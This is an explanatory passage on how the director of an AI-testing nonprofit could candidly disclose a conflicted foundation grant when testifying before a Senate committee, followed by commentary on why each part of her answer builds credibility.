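Suppose that the director of a nonprofit that tests AI models is testifying for a bill that would make outside tests compulsory. One foundation provides $6 million of her $10 million budget, and it owns shares in an AI company that the bill would cover. A senator asks whether an AI investor is paying for her testimony. If the facts support it, she could say:

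> Largely, yes. One foundation gave us $6 million last year, which was 60 per cent of our budget. It owns shares in a company that this bill would regulate, so it could gain or lose money from your decision. Our grant agreement gives the foundation no say in what we publish, and I've brought a copy for the committee. I can't promise that the money has never influenced us, because people are bad at noticing such influence on themselves. The company opposes compulsory testing, which we support. We also asked for the exemption for small developers, because without it the bill might have protected that company from competition. We won't take any of the paid testing work that the bill would create. I'd rather you didn't rely on my word about the danger. The company's incident report describes the failure I told you about, and a university team with separate funding found the same problem. If you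 conclude that they're wrong, you should vote against this bill.

She begins with "largely, yes" because the senator is mostly right and a witness who starts with her organisation's mission looks evasive. The amount and the percentage show how dependent the organisation is. She says the foundation could "gain or lose" because the effect on the company's share price depends on details nobody in the room knows.

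The senators can read the grant agreement themselves. If it does not protect the organisation's independence, she has to leave that sentence out and should try to have the agreement changed before she testifies again. The admission that follows is the riskiest part because an opponent could cut it into a ten-second video. She includes it because she can't know that the money has had no influence, and a false assurance would make the rest of her testimony less believable.

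Her disagreement with the company counters the suspicion that she speaks for it. This would be weak on its own, because a company can publicly oppose a bill and still gain from it, so she also addresses competition. The promise to refuse testing work will cost her organisation money. Without it, the organisation could profit directly from the law she recommends, and would no longer meet Jeffrey Berry's definition of a public interest group.

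The last part gives the senators two sources that do not depend on her and tells them what should change their minds. She needs to check beforehand that the university team has separate funding, because a staff member will probably look it up that afternoon.

She doesn't mention the senator's own donations from technology companies, because mentioning them would start a quarrel without answering him. She also says nothing about the foundation's good intentions, which may be genuine but don't answer his question about money.

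The senator may then ask whether the advocate's organisation would survive if the foundation stopped funding it. If it has $4 million in reserves and its other donors keep giving, she should say that it could cover the missing $500,000 a month for about eight months. After that, it would have to cut its budget by more than half unless it found new donors.
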